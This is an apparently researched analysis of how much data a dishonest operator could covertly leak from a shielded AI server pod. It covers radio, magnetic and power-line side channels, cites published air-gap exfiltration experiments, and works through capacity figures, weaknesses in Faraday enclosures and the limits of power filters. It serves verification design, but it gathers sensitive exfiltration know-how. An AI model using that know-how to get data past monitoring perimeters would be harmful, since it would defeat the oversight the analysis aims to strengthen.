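Those figures don't fully support the argument, because the field fades gradually between 200 Hz and 100 kHz, and a thinner sheet lets higher frequencies through. A sender with 5 kHz of usable bandwidth would need an SNR of only 0 dB to reach 5 kb/s. MIRI's conclusion may well be right, since the magnetic channels it cites carried at most 100 b/s, but it depends on weak signals as well as low frequencies. A hidden coil with plenty of power would need to be checked separately.

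### Many channels at once

If two channels don't interfere with each other, the operator can use both, and their capacities add. MIRI's pod has 64 power cables. If each had 10 kHz of bandwidth at an SNR of 0 dB, each could carry 10 kb/s, for a total of 640 kb/s. At 20 dB, the total would be about 4.3 Mb/s. MIRI chose these SNRs for illustration and did not measure them.

All the routes therefore share the 5 kb/s cap. If the 64 power cables used all of it, each could carry only 78 b/s, and the SNR on each would have to be held down to about −23 dB. If a single cable used the whole cap, holding its SNR to −4 dB would be enough. With 64 cables instead of one, the defender needs an extra 19 dB of suppression on every cable, before leaving any allowance for radio, sound or coolant.

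Adding channels helps the operator most when each channel has its own limit on signal strength, such as one set by a sensor on each cable. If the operator has a fixed total power to divide among equally noisy channels, and the SNR is already low, adding channels barely increases the rate, for the same reason that widening the band barely increases it.

### Can a defender list every channel?

Channel capacities add, so a defender must limit every channel to limit the total. MIRI's case therefore depends on its claim that a defender can cover every channel.

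Only a few things can carry information across a perimeter: electric and magnetic fields, electromagnetic waves (including light), vibration, heat, and moving matter, including people. Gravitational waves could also carry a signal in principle, but nobody could fit a useful transmitter into a server. MIRI's list covers these carriers, sorted mostly by the material the signal travels through, but it comes from a survey of known attacks rather than a derivation from physical principles.

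Past surprising attacks fit the claim. They used radio, sound and light, which were all familiar, and the surprise was in how the information got into them. MIRI recalls that in 1985 Wim van Eck showed how to reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from its stray radio waves. In 2013, researchers including the cryptographer Adi Shamir recovered encryption keys from the high-pitched sound of a computer's electronics. In 2020, others pointed a telescope at a hanging lightbulb and recovered speech from the tiny changes in brightness that occurred as sound in the room made the bulb vibrate.

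So a defender should limit each medium at the perimeter, whatever produced the signal. Covering the window would have blocked the telescope's view of the lightbulb, but soundproofing the room would not have. A wall that blocks all radio waves also stops radio signals produced by methods nobody has thought of yet.

Some entries on the list are so broad that a defender could tick off every one and still leave some frequencies untested. "Electromagnetic", for example, covers everything from mains frequencies to X-rays, while the enclosure tests that MIRI cites cover 100 MHz to 10 GHz. MIRI also sets aside heat, gravitational waves and radioactive channels, arguing that low frequencies limit their rate. That is convincing for heat but not for all ionising radiation. An X-ray tube can switch on and off thousands of times a second, and energetic X-rays pass through thin steel. Inspectors or a radiation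 detector would probably find such a tube if somebody thought to look for one.

Leaving a channel off the list matters much less if the channel is slow. For example, MIRI does not list fan speed or coolant flow rate. If either takes a second or more to change, its bandwidth is below about 1 Hz, and even an SNR of 30 dB would give only about 10 b/s. The list has to be complete only for fast channels and for slow ones of which the operator could use hundreds.

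A fast channel missing from the list would do the most damage if ordinary servers could use it with software alone. The defender would have no filter or jammer for it, no sensor to detect it and no hidden device to find. The operator would run almost no risk of exposure, so the deterrent against a covert adversary would largely disappear. If the channel needed special hardware, inspections would still help somewhat, because an inspector who opens a server can notice a part that doesn't belong without knowing what it transmits.

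MIRI expects the parties to an agreement to build a prototype and attack it before they rely on it. Such a test could reveal a channel that had been overlooked. Finding none would be weaker evidence that none exists, because a state that already knew of one would have good reason not to mention it.

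## How much can radio and magnetic emissions from servers carry?

Ordinary computers can send data by radio without added hardware. In *BitJabber* (2020), Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos made a Dell desktop transmit 300 kb/s to an antenna beside it, 60 times the rate MIRI would tolerate from a whole pod. Their computer was running little else and stood in an office without shielding. A rack of AI servers is a very different transmitter, and a defender can shield it with metal.

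### Why computers radiate

A steady current produces a steady magnetic field, which fades quickly with distance. A changing current also produces electromagnetic waves, which travel much further. Nearly every current in a computer keeps changing, so nearly every wire acts as a small antenna.

Memory is one of the strongest sources. A processor exchanges data with its memory chips over a bus, which is a set of parallel wires on the circuit board. A clock signal that switches hundreds of millions of times a second keeps both ends in step. Guri (2024) explains in *RAMBO* that the frequency of the radiation depends mainly on the clock speed, and that faster buses with more wires can emit more. The clock produces a strong radio tone that changes when software uses the memory heavily, so a program can alter the signal without special privileges.

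Regulations limit how much a product may emit at any one frequency. To comply, most manufacturers make the clock's frequency wander slightly, which spreads the energy over a wider band without removing it. Zhan and colleagues showed that a receiver can undo the spreading, because the wandering follows a simple repeating pattern. This restores the clock's tone and weakens unrelated noise.

Voltage regulators radiate at much lower frequencies. A laptop's power supply delivers 10 to 20 volts, but its processor needs only about 1 volt, so a regulator draws current from the supply in short bursts, one every 1 to 4 microseconds. Sehatbakhsh, Yilmaz and colleagues report in *A New Side-Channel Vulnerability on Modern Computers by Exploiting Electromagnetic Emanations* (2020) that these bursts produce a signal at 250 kHz to 1 MHz, with weaker copies at multiples of that frequency. The signal is strong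 when the processor is busy and fades when it is idle, because the regulator then skips some bursts to save energy. Gu, Chen and colleagues found in *An Electromagnetic Covert Channel based on Neural Network Architecture* that the regulators on two small NVIDIA boards responded similarly to the GPU's workload.

The cables that power a GPU carry large currents that vary more slowly. Xiao, Feng and Han, in *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, note that a consumer GPU drawing 100 to 450 watts at 12 volts needs roughly 8 to 38 amperes. A long straight wire carrying a current *I* produces a magnetic field of

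*B* = μ₀*I* / (2π*r*)

at a distance *r*, where μ₀ is a physical constant. At 10 cm from a wire carrying 30 amperes, the field is 60 microtesla, about as strong as the Earth's. In practice a return wire carries the same current back and cancels much of the field, especially further away.

### From TEMPEST to air-gap research

Intelligence agencies were the first to study these emissions. According to MIRI, the US National Security Agency and its allies discovered that the cathode-ray monitors of the time, and their cables, gave off radio waves from which a receiver could reconstruct the picture. The agency's code name, TEMPEST, came to refer to the field of emission security. Van Eck made the problem public in 1985 by demonstrating that someone could eavesdrop from a van outside the building.

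Van Eck eavesdropped on an ordinary computer that leaked by accident. In 1973, Butler Lampson had described software that leaks data deliberately, but he was thinking of programs on a shared machine. The survey *Mind The Gap* (2024) traces deliberate leaks by radio to Markus Kuhn, who made a computer's video card broadcast data.

From 2014, Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University and his colleagues published a long series of such attacks on air-gapped computers, which have no network connection. AirHopper transmitted through the video hardware, GSMem through the memory bus and USBee through the USB connectors. LANTENNA (2021) used network cables, and SATAn (2022) used the hard drive's cable. *A High-Speed, Long-Distance and Wall-Penetrating Covert Channel Based on EM Emanations* (Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, 2022) lists radio attacks from the series for comparison, and none of those exceeded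 1 kb/s. It also lists EMLoRa, by another group, which reached only 14 b/s but worked at 250 metres.

In these papers, an attacker has to get malicious software onto somebody else's computer and keep the owner from noticing it. An operator hiding its own workload can install the software itself.

### What the experiments measured

The table gives the main results. The error column shows the share of bits that arrived wrong.

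| Experiment | Sender | Distance | Rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, 2020 | Memory clock of a desktop | Antenna beside the computer | 300 kb/s | 0.9% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2020 | Memory clock of a desktop | Next room, through 15 cm of concrete | 100 kb/s | Under 0.5% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2022 | Memory clock of a newer desktop in a case of metal and plastic | 6 m | 1 kb/s | About 0.1% |
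| Guri, 2024 | Memory buses of three desktops | 3 m | 1 kb/s | 2–4% |
| Guri, 2024 | Memory buses of three desktops | 7 m | 100 b/s | 0% |
| Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, 2020 | Voltage regulators of six laptops | 10 cm | 1–3.7 kb/s | 0.2–3% |
| Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, 2020 | Voltage regulator of one laptop | 2.5 m | 1.1 kb/s | 0.8% |
| Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, 2020 | Voltage regulator of a laptop | 1.5 m, including a 35 cm wall | 0.8 kb/s | 0.6% |
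| ODINI (Guri and colleagues) | Magnetic field from a processor | 1.5 m | 40 b/s | 30% |
| MAGNETO (Guri and colleagues) | Magnetic field from a processor | 12.5 cm | 5 b/s | None after correction |
| Xiao and colleagues | Magnetic field from three consumer GPUs | 10 cm | About 133 b/s | 1.2–3% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Radio emission from a GPU's memory | 14 m | 133 b/s | Under 0.7% |

A high error rate makes a channel slower than it looks, because the sender has to add redundant bits so that the receiver can correct the mistakes. If a fraction *e* of the bits arrive wrong at random, each transmitted bit can carry at most

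1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

bits of useful data. At 3% errors, Guri's 1 kb/s is worth about 800 b/s. At 30% errors, ODINI's 40 b/s is worth less than 5 b/s.

Some of the figures are uncertain. The ODINI and MAGNETO results come from comparisons by Zhan and colleagues and by MIRI, but Xiao and colleagues list them at 10 b/s over 20 cm and 0.2 b/s over 10 cm, respectively. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues write that their fastest laptop had an error rate below 0.1%, but their results table gives 3%. The 2022 paper on BitJabber lists 300 kb/s, 0.1% errors and 6 metres in a single row, although its distance tests went no higher than 100 kb/s, and the error rate of about 0.1% at 6 metres applies to 1 kb/s.

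Distance weakened the signals far more than walls did. In Guri's tests, the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 38 dB at 50 cm to 8 dB at 7 metres. Zhan and colleagues got similar results over the same distance with and without the office wall. The computer's case made a large difference. In the 2020 experiments, they could pick up a usable signal about 3 metres from a computer in a metal case, but more than 8 metres away after they replaced one metal panel with tempered glass.

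### What an eavesdropper can learn from a GPU

All the senders in the table ran software written to produce a strong, regular signal. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) instead studied what a GPU leaks when it is simply running a model. Their concern was theft, so they tried to recover the model's weights.

They focused on Tensor Cores, the parts of an NVIDIA GPU that multiply small blocks of numbers and do most of the arithmetic in large models. Their method, correlation power analysis, requires the attacker to know the model's inputs. The attacker guesses the value of one weight and calculates how the chip's energy use should vary from input to input if the guess is right. With enough recordings, the predictions from the correct guess usually match the measured emissions better than those from wrong guesses.

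The first target was a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board with its silicon exposed. The researchers placed a probe directly over the chip and recovered all 288 one-byte weights in the first layer of a two-layer image-recognition network. They needed roughly 100,000 to 300,000 recordings, while an earlier attack on a GPU's simpler general-purpose cores had needed millions. By combining several moments at which the chip used the same weight, they reduced this to about 10,000 in one example. But they chose the inputs, setting most of them to zero so that only one weight affected each result. An eavesdropper who can't choose the inputs would have a much harder task.

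The second target was an RTX 4090, a powerful gaming GPU, running Meta's small language model Llama 3.2 1B. With a nearby antenna, the researchers could count the tokens the model generated, because each one produced a distinct burst of activity. They could also see that processing more requests at once took longer. Statistical tests showed that the emissions changed with the input and with the value of a single weight.

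Recovering a weight from a distance was much harder. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in a calculation, which left 5,106 possible values for the eighth. They made 2 million recordings from 100 cm away, with glass between the GPU and the antenna. In the three examples they published, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. They did not recover a layer of the language model, and they describe the long-range attack as not yet practical.

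A cooperating sender is far faster. Picking one value out of 5,106 conveys about 12 bits, which BitJabber can send in 40 microseconds. *Kraken* is therefore a poor guide to what a dishonest operator could smuggle out, and the operator has no need to steal weights it already owns. The result matters more for protecting the operator from the verifier, whose equipment might stand within a metre of the servers. The verifier might also compare the token counts with the traffic the operator had declared, though picking out one GPU among hundreds would be difficult.

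Gu and colleagues altered an image classifier so that its running time depended on its answer. They ran it on two small computing boards and read every answer correctly from the regulator's emissions. Because the model itself sends the data, a search for suspicious programs might miss it. An operator could declare the model, and a second run would reproduce the recorded answers, so matching outputs don't prove that a workload has no hidden channel. The leak is small, since an answer that picks one of ten categories carries at most 3.3 bits.

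### Why Cankaya changed his assessment

In April 2026, Cankaya wrote that physical side channels posed "negligible risk" to a system of network taps, as long as the data centre had some rudimentary defences. In his survey for MIRI that May, six years after BitJabber became public, he expected radio emission from stock components and signals in power lines to be among the most critical channels.

The most likely explanation is that he was working from different figures. The April note put the fastest radio channel at around 1 kb/s at 3 metres, the rate Guri achieved, so a single question and answer of tens of kilobytes would take minutes to send. The May survey cited BitJabber's 300 kb/s. The conclusion depends on which figure is used, because one unshielded computer would be well within a cap of 5 kb/s at the first rate and far beyond it at the second.

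The April note understated how much an operator could send even at 1 kb/s. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer compressed to 1.5 bits per token would take 1.5 seconds to send.

The two assessments are also more compatible than they look. In April, Cankaya judged the risk that would remain after a defender added jamming and acoustic noise. In May, he was deciding which channels to block first if time were short, and he still expected the defences to work.

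### From a desktop to a rack

Zhan and colleagues write that servers emit as strongly as desktops, but all three machines they tested were desktops. The GPU experiments used gaming cards and small development boards. Any figure for a rack of AI servers is therefore extrapolated from other hardware.

The rate from a rack is likely to be lower, for several reasons. Zhan and colleagues ran their sender on mostly idle computers, and they suspect that other programs using the memory caused some of the errors. Many servers in a rack also have clocks at the same frequency, so a receiver would have to separate one server's signal from the rest. In NVIDIA's current racks, the accelerators' memory sits inside the chip package, where the wires are much shorter than on a desktop's circuit board. The main processors in these racks use low-power memory, which Zhan and colleagues associate with weaker emissions.

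Performance also varies between ordinary desktops. When Zhan and colleagues repeated the earlier GSMem attack at 1 kb/s, the error rate ranged from zero on one machine to 4.7% on another. Yu, Fu and colleagues argue that earlier attacks of this kind are less convincing because they relied on ideal radio conditions and fixed positions.

Fixed positions are no obstacle to an operator, who can mount an antenna permanently in the next rack, less than a metre from the sender. The operator can also pause other work during a transmission, choose a leakier chassis, and buy a better receiver than the cheap one Zhan and colleagues used. A busy machine may not be much of an obstacle either. When Sehatbakhsh and colleagues ran a demanding program in the background, they had to lower the transmission rate by only 15% on average to keep the errors about the same.

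If conditions in a rack made each server send data 100 times slower than BitJabber, each could still send 3 kb/s, and two servers that didn't interfere with each other would exceed the cap for a pod. The verifier would have to be confident of a much larger reduction before leaving the servers unshielded.

The verifier needs a barrier outside the servers, because many of the countermeasures in these papers rely on an owner who wants to stop the leak. Such an owner could run a program that disturbs the memory's rhythm, or buy computers whose clock speeds vary unpredictably. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues found that turning off all of a laptop's power-saving states made the regulator's signal constant but wasted energy. A dishonest operator could turn those states back on. The setting also doesn't always work. Gu and colleagues could still distinguish busy from idle on one of their boards, whatever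 they changed.

### How a metal enclosure works

A Faraday cage is a metal enclosure that blocks electric fields and radio waves. When a radio wave hits the metal, it drives currents in the surface, and these currents cancel the wave further in. The distance over which the wave's strength falls to about 37% is the skin depth:

δ = √(ρ / (π*f*μ))

Here ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, μ is its magnetic permeability (how strongly it responds to a magnetic field), and *f* is the frequency. Each skin depth of metal weakens the signal by about 9 dB.

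MIRI puts the skin depth of mild steel at about 7 micrometres at 800 MHz, the frequency of the faster memory clock in the 2020 BitJabber tests. A sheet one millimetre thick is therefore about 140 skin depths and would weaken the signal by more than 1,200 dB, which no transmitter could overcome. Even a tenth of a millimetre would weaken it by over 120 dB.

Real enclosures block far less signal than their walls alone would. The tested designs that MIRI cites reach only about 100 dB, because signals escape through seams, vents and cable openings. Thicker walls would barely reduce this leakage.

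A seam leaks because it interrupts the currents that cancel the wave. The currents have to flow around the gap, which makes the gap itself behave like an antenna. Its length matters much more than its width, so a long crack too narrow for a sheet of paper can leak badly. A gap half a wavelength long offers almost no protection. That is about 19 cm at 800 MHz, but only 2.7 cm at 5.5 GHz, where Xiao and colleagues picked up their GPU. For shorter gaps, engineers use the approximation

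shielding in dB ≈ 20 log₁₀(λ / 2*L*)

where λ is the wavelength and *L* is the length of the gap. A gap of 1 cm limits the shielding to about 25 dB at 800 MHz and 9 dB at 5.5 GHz. Builders of shielded rooms therefore fasten panels at close intervals and line the door frames with springy metal strips, which keep the door in electrical contact all the way round. Paint, dirt or a bent strip can break the contact.

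MIRI's low-cost design encloses at least five sides of the pod, and MIRI suggests that metal sheets under the racks may be enough for the floor. If those sheets don't connect to the walls, they leave a gap several metres long.

A metal cable that passes through a hole in the enclosure can leak more signal than the hole itself, because the part inside picks up the signal and the part outside radiates it. Power cables therefore need filters, and MIRI would electrically connect metal water pipes to the enclosure wall. Optical fibre doesn't conduct electricity, so it needs only a small hole, as long as the cable has no metal reinforcement.

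Air needs larger openings, which a defender can cover with a honeycomb vent, a panel of many narrow metal tubes. Air flows straight through, but a radio wave can't travel freely down a tube narrower than half its wavelength. It fades by about 27 dB for each tube width it travels. A square tube 5 mm across blocks frequencies below 30 GHz, and if it is 25 mm long, it weakens signals far below that limit by about 135 dB. A whole panel weakens signals less than a single tube does, because it has many tubes and a seam around its edge. A wire through one of the tubes would also defeat the panel, since a wave can follow the wire.

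MIRI would route cables, water and air through conduits with at least two right-angle bends. The bends block any straight path out, but they aren't a reliable barrier on their own because metal ducts can carry radio waves around corners. A duct more than about 19 cm wide would carry a signal at 800 MHz. Lining the duct with radio-absorbing material would help, as would a honeycomb vent across it. MIRI combines the bends with honeycomb and relies on jamming to cover what still escapes. It doesn't expect a cheap enclosure to reach 100 dB, given how much air, power and fibre an AI rack needs.

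Partial shielding still lowers the data rate considerably. In open air, 40 dB of shielding weakens a signal as much as moving the receiver 100 times further away. Guri measured a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB at 1 metre. Shielding of 40 dB would lower this to −10 dB and, by the Shannon–Hartley formula, cut the capacity by a factor of about 70. Each further 10 dB would cut the capacity roughly tenfold. An attacker could recover some of the lost signal with a more directional antenna, so the defender needs extra shielding as a margin.

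### Why slow magnetic fields get through

The skin depth grows as the frequency falls, so a sheet that completely blocks emissions from a memory clock may barely weaken the field around a power cable. The table shows the loss within a 1 mm copper sheet.

| Source | Frequency | Skin depth in copper | Loss in 1 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory clock | 800 MHz | 0.0023 mm | Over 3,000 dB |
| Voltage regulator | 1 MHz | 0.065 mm | About 130 dB |
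| GPU power cable | 1 kHz | 2.1 mm | About 4 dB |

Steel absorbs more of a low-frequency magnetic field than copper does because it is magnetic, but a thin steel sheet still lets some of the field through. Xiao and colleagues put a computer inside a Faraday cage and received 72 b/s from its GPU with a sensor in a nearby drawer, with fewer than 1% of the bits wrong. With error correction, the rate fell to 41 b/s and almost no errors remained. ODINI and MAGNETO had already sent data through a Faraday cage and a shielded bag, using only the CPU.

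Distance is a better defence against these fields than metal. In Xiao and colleagues' test, 5.5% of the bits arrived wrong at 35 cm from the computer. Their top rate was 133 b/s, so to exceed 5 kb/s an operator would need 38 GPUs transmitting at once, each with its own sensor about 10 cm away and little interference from its neighbours. The GPUs in MIRI's pod sit close together, so each sensor would pick up signals from many of them.

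These results support MIRI's decision to leave magnetic fields out of its defences where the perimeter surrounds a whole pod and the operator's equipment outside it stays at least a metre away. A perimeter around each rack is riskier, because the operator would have servers on both sides of a thin metal sheet and could hide sensors in the neighbouring rack.

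## Can data leave through the power supply?

A defender can replace copper network cables with fibre and metal pipes with plastic, but power has to enter the enclosure over metal. A server draws more current when it works harder, so software can send data to anyone measuring the current in the cable by varying the workload. *PowerHammer* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this at 1,000 b/s with an ordinary desktop computer. A hidden transmitter wired to the cable could send several megabits per second. Filters can stop the fastest signals, but they have to let slow ones through along with the mains current.

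### From the chip to the grid

Electricity passes through several stages between the grid and the chip, and each one alters a signal travelling the other way.

The first stage is the voltage regulator beside the chip, which holds the chip's voltage steady. When the chip needs more power, the regulator draws more current from the server's 12-volt supply. It can follow changes in demand up to tens of kilohertz, so it filters out very little of the program's activity.

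The server's power supply turns alternating current from the mains into 12-volt direct current. Islam and Ren (2018) explain in *Ohm's Law in Data Centers* that a "power factor correction" circuit inside it makes the current follow the smooth wave of the mains voltage. Capacitors after this circuit store a little energy, so fast swings in the load barely reach the mains. But the circuit switches 40,000 to 100,000 times a second, which leaves a ripple on the mains cable that grows with the server's load.

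Next, a power distribution unit connects many servers to a shared feed but does little to smooth out changes in their power draw. The feed usually comes from an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries keep the servers running if the grid fails. Many UPSs convert the incoming alternating current to direct current and back, which partly separates the servers from the grid.

Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rented Oscillations*, modelled the server supply and the UPS to find out whether someone renting servers could disturb the grid. The table applies their formula to load swings at four frequencies.

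| Frequency of the load swing | Share left after the server supply | Share left after the server supply and the UPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 100% | 101% |
| 10 Hz | 110% | 124% |
| 100 Hz | 47% | 10% |
| 1 kHz | 5% | 0.07% |

Alexakis and colleagues were interested in swings below about 10 Hz, so the figures for 1 kHz are rough.

Real equipment can behave differently. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) measured the current at each stage between three GPU workstations and a small test grid. The workstations' power supplies absorbed most of the high-frequency signal but slightly amplified changes below about 300 Hz. The UPS amplified changes between 200 and 700 Hz. The fast load swings had pushed it out of its normal operating mode, and it turned some of their energy into slower disturbances. Those disturbances might still carry data, because they depend on what the sender did.

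The UPS doesn't help if it is outside the perimeter. If each pod has its own perimeter, the operator could put a receiver on the cable between the pod and the UPS. Only the server supplies would then weaken the signal, as in the middle column of the table.

### What ordinary software can send

Guri and colleagues wrote a program that switched a computer's processor between heavy work and idling. They measured the resulting changes in current with a cheap sensor clamped around the power cable. A desktop sent 1,000 b/s without errors, but an IBM server did much worse, with a signal about 15 dB weaker than the desktop's at frequencies above 12 kHz.

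The sensor also worked at the building's main electrical panel, though it could receive only 10 b/s from the desktop. The panel carried noise from all the other equipment on the same circuit. Distance was not the main problem, because indoor wiring weakens such signals by only about 10 dB per kilometre.

In a 2023 experiment described in *Data Leakage in Isolated Virtualized Enterprise Computing Systems*, Wolf, Larson and Thornton plugged their receiver into a wall outlet near a rack of ten servers. They could detect one server switching between idle and full load every second from changes in the electrical noise at 30 to 40 kHz. The other servers were doing little at the time, and the researchers warn that a busy rack might hide the signal.

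| Experiment | Sender | Receiver | Rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guri and colleagues | Desktop | On the computer's power cable | 1,000 b/s | 0% |
| Guri and colleagues | Server | On the server's power cable | 100 b/s | 0% |
| Guri and colleagues | Server | On the server's power cable | 333 b/s | 4.8% |
| Guri and colleagues | Server | On the server's power cable | 500 b/s | 26% |
| Guri and colleagues | Desktop | At the building's electrical panel | 10 b/s | 4.2% |
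| Wolf and colleagues | One server in a rack of ten | At a nearby wall outlet | About 1 b/s | Not measured |

The server's best result is about 240 b/s after error correction. About 21 such servers, each on its own cable, would together reach MIRI's cap of 5 kb/s for a pod.

Guri and colleagues also suggest that the desktop could reach 4,000 b/s by using eight frequencies instead of two. But their formula gives 3,000 b/s, and eight frequencies would require a 35 kHz band, while their receiver covered only 24 kHz. They report no error rate for this version, so 1,000 b/s remains the highest measured rate.

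As with radio, an operator could probably do better by using a more sensitive receiver and running no other programs. In Guri and colleagues' tests, heavy calculations on the same computer greatly increased the errors. An operator could also use GPUs, which draw far more power than the processors in these experiments.

### Bit2Watt and Watt2Bit

Ji and colleagues studied how quickly software can change a GPU's power draw. Their main concern, which they call Bit2Watt, was that a customer renting many GPUs could destabilise a local grid that relies on solar inverters. They use "Watt2Bit" for the effects that the disturbed power could have on computing, including shutdowns and data leaks.

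A program written for the purpose could switch an RTX 4090 gaming card between high and low power up to 6,000 times a second, with swings of 248 watts. An A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, reached 5,000 Hz with swings of 135 watts. Altering the training of a small language model also produced swings of 215 watts on the A100 at up to 3,000 Hz, but the researchers could not control the frequency precisely.

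These swings were measured on the 12-volt lines that feed the GPU, before the server's power supply could smooth them. The results show that a GPU can produce a 6,000 Hz signal, but not that the signal reaches the mains at full strength.

Alexakis and colleagues found a much lower limit. Their GPU, a newer workstation model, followed a commanded pattern well up to about 2 Hz and stopped following it above about 5 Hz. The two groups used different programs and measuring equipment, so the lower limit may come from the software rather than the chip, and defenders should plan for the higher one.

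The Watt2Bit data test switched the GPU load at 2,000 Hz to send a one and at 200 Hz to send a zero. Each bit lasted 10 milliseconds, which gives 100 b/s. An antenna close to the equipment picked up radio noise between 600 and 1,180 kHz, and a decoder compared the energy in two parts of that range. Ji and colleagues report an accuracy above 99% and show a 50-bit message that arrived without an error. Even if 5% of bits were wrong on average, a 50-bit message would arrive intact about 8% of the time, so this message alone is weak evidence of the accuracy.

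An antenna received the signal in this test, so the result provides little evidence about what can leave through a power cable. A metal enclosure would block most radio noise at those frequencies.

We can roughly estimate the signal on each power cable. If the power draw of all 576 GPUs in MIRI's pod swung by 135 watts in unison, the total swing would be about 78 kilowatts. In Alexakis and colleagues' model, 5% of a 1 kHz swing gets past the server power supplies, which leaves about 3.9 kilowatts. Divided among the pod's 64 power cables, that is 61 watts each, or about a quarter of an ampere at 230 volts. By comparison, the desktop in Guri and colleagues' experiment produced a signal of at most about 0.02 amperes.

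The pod's signal would therefore be more than ten times as strong, but its cables would also be much noisier than a desktop's. None of these experiments used an AI rack, so the signal-to-noise ratio is unknown. Synchronising the GPUs looks feasible, since Ji and colleagues calculated that timing errors of 100 microseconds would weaken a 2 kHz signal by only about 20%.

Routine monitoring would probably miss such a signal. The power distribution units that Ji and colleagues examined report one reading a second, which averages out thousands of swings. The researchers detected the swings much more reliably with dedicated sensors that measured electrical noise on the power line and near the GPU's regulator. A verifier would need fast sensors of its own, because the operator controls the servers' built-in ones.

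### Signals from added hardware

A transmitter wired directly to the mains side of a server's power supply avoids the smoothing. Household power-line modems use the same method to send internet traffic through a home's wiring. MIRI treats several megabits per second as the minimum such hardware could achieve. At 5 Mb/s, a single cable would carry a thousand times MIRI's cap for the whole pod.

An inspector might struggle to recognise a transmitter inside a power supply. Every server supply already contains a circuit that switches the current tens of thousands of times a second, and a modified version could look much like the original.

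The power cables could also carry data into the pod. Islam and Ren note that modern server power supplies often contain a fast voltage sensor for power factor correction. An operator could vary the voltage outside the pod and read the changes from this sensor. Short instructions can already enter over the tapped link, so an inbound power signal would matter mainly for large files, such as an undeclared model.

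### What an outsider can learn

Power use also leaks information unintentionally. Islam and Ren studied data centres where several companies keep their own servers but share the power supply. They worried that a malicious tenant might try to overload the supply and cause an outage. To do this, the tenant would need to know when the others were using the most power.

When other tenants draw more current, the voltage at the attacker's own server falls by only a few millivolts. The output of the UPS can vary by as much as 5 volts, so the voltage is a poor guide to the other tenants' load. The ripple from the power factor correction circuits is much more useful, because its frequency is far above that of the mains and it grows with the load. Different models of power supply also switch at slightly different frequencies, so the attacker can distinguish groups of servers.

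Islam and Ren tested this for 12 hours on 13 servers divided among four tenants, one of them the attacker. The strength of the ripple correlated with the power use of the other three tenants at 0.90 to 0.98. The attacker could use this to time its overloads, catching 64% of the moments when an attack would work while attacking no more than 10% of the time.

We can estimate how much information the ripple carried. If the readings follow a bell curve, a correlation of *r* corresponds to at most

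½ log₂(1 / (1 − *r*²))

bits per reading. This gives 1.2 bits at a correlation of 0.90 and 2.3 bits at 0.98. The attacker took one reading a second, so it learned at most about 2 b/s about each tenant. The true figure is lower, since a server's power use in one second is usually close to what it was in the last.

Other researchers have tried to work out what kind of model a GPU is running. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) studied transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with several "attention heads" that relate the words of a text to one another. Larger transformers use more power and heat the chip faster.

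The researchers recorded the power and temperature of an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU, seven times a second for two minutes. A classifier trained on these traces identified the model's family with an average accuracy above 89%, and got the number of layers and attention heads right in every test. But it could identify only the types of model it had been trained on, and the researchers let the GPU cool to 28°C before each recording.

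Identifying one model out of eight requires leaking only 3 bits of information. Over two minutes, that is 0.025 bits per second, which would be far too slow for copying the model's weights.

*Energon* used readings from the GPU's own monitoring software, not from a power cable. Several customers can share one GPU, and each can read the whole GPU's power and temperature without special privileges. NVIDIA responded that operators should turn these readings off where security matters more than having them. A verifier might want to use the readings to check which kind of model is running, but a dishonest operator could falsify them.

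A computer's USB and display ports can also leak information through the power they supply. Arefin and Serwadda (2024), in *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights*, plugged a small device into one of these ports and measured the power it received. When a GPU suddenly draws more power, it slightly disturbs the supply that all the ports share, and the researchers could use these disturbances to identify the type of neural network that was running. A defender therefore has to check every powered connector that crosses the perimeter.

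### What a power filter blocks

A power filter lets the slow mains current through and blocks faster signals. The simplest form has a coil in line with the current and a capacitor across the cable. The coil resists current more strongly as the frequency rises, while the capacitor gives fast signals an easy path back to their source. Above a cut-off frequency, an ideal filter of this kind weakens a signal by a further 40 dB for every tenfold increase in frequency.

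Such a filter with a cut-off at 10 kHz would weaken a power-line modem's 1 MHz signal by 80 dB. It would weaken the 40 kHz ripple from a server supply by only 24 dB, so a defender would need several filter stages in a row. Real filters also let a little of the highest frequencies leak past their components. The defender should mount the filter where the cable passes through the enclosure wall, so that the blocked signal can't jump from the cable inside to the cable outside.

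Ordinary interference filters don't stop data from leaking through power cables. American rules limit the noise equipment can put on these cables only above 150 or 450 kHz, depending on the rule, and manufacturers design their filters for that range. Guri and colleagues transmitted data below 24 kHz, where most of these filters have little effect. Several companies sell much better filters, which they test against the US government's TEMPEST standards for preventing leaks.

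Even these filters have to let through a range of low frequencies, called the passband. Mains current alternates at 50 or 60 Hz, and MIRI estimates that a filter has to pass everything up to at least ten times that frequency to avoid wasting a lot of power. Commercial TEMPEST filters usually pass frequencies up to several kilohertz. Lowering the cut-off tenfold requires a hundredfold increase in the product of the coil's inductance and the capacitor's capacitance, in parts that also have to carry a rack's full current.

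Most signals that software can produce fit within this passband. All the GPU load swings that Ji and colleagues measured were at 6 kHz or below. A receiver can subtract the mains wave, so it does not mask these signals.

The Shannon–Hartley formula gives how much data the passband could carry. The table compares the earlier example of 10 kHz on each of the pod's 64 cables with a passband of 600 Hz, about the narrowest that MIRI considers practical.

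| Passband | Signal-to-noise ratio | One cable | 64 cables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 Hz | 0 dB | 0.6 kb/s | 38 kb/s |
| 600 Hz | 20 dB | 4 kb/s | 256 kb/s |
| 10 kHz | 0 dB | 10 kb/s | 640 kb/s |
| 10 kHz | 20 dB | 67 kb/s | 4.3 Mb/s |

Every row exceeds the 5 kb/s cap, the last by a factor of about 850. Even the best filters are therefore not enough on their own unless the signal in the passband is much weaker than the noise.

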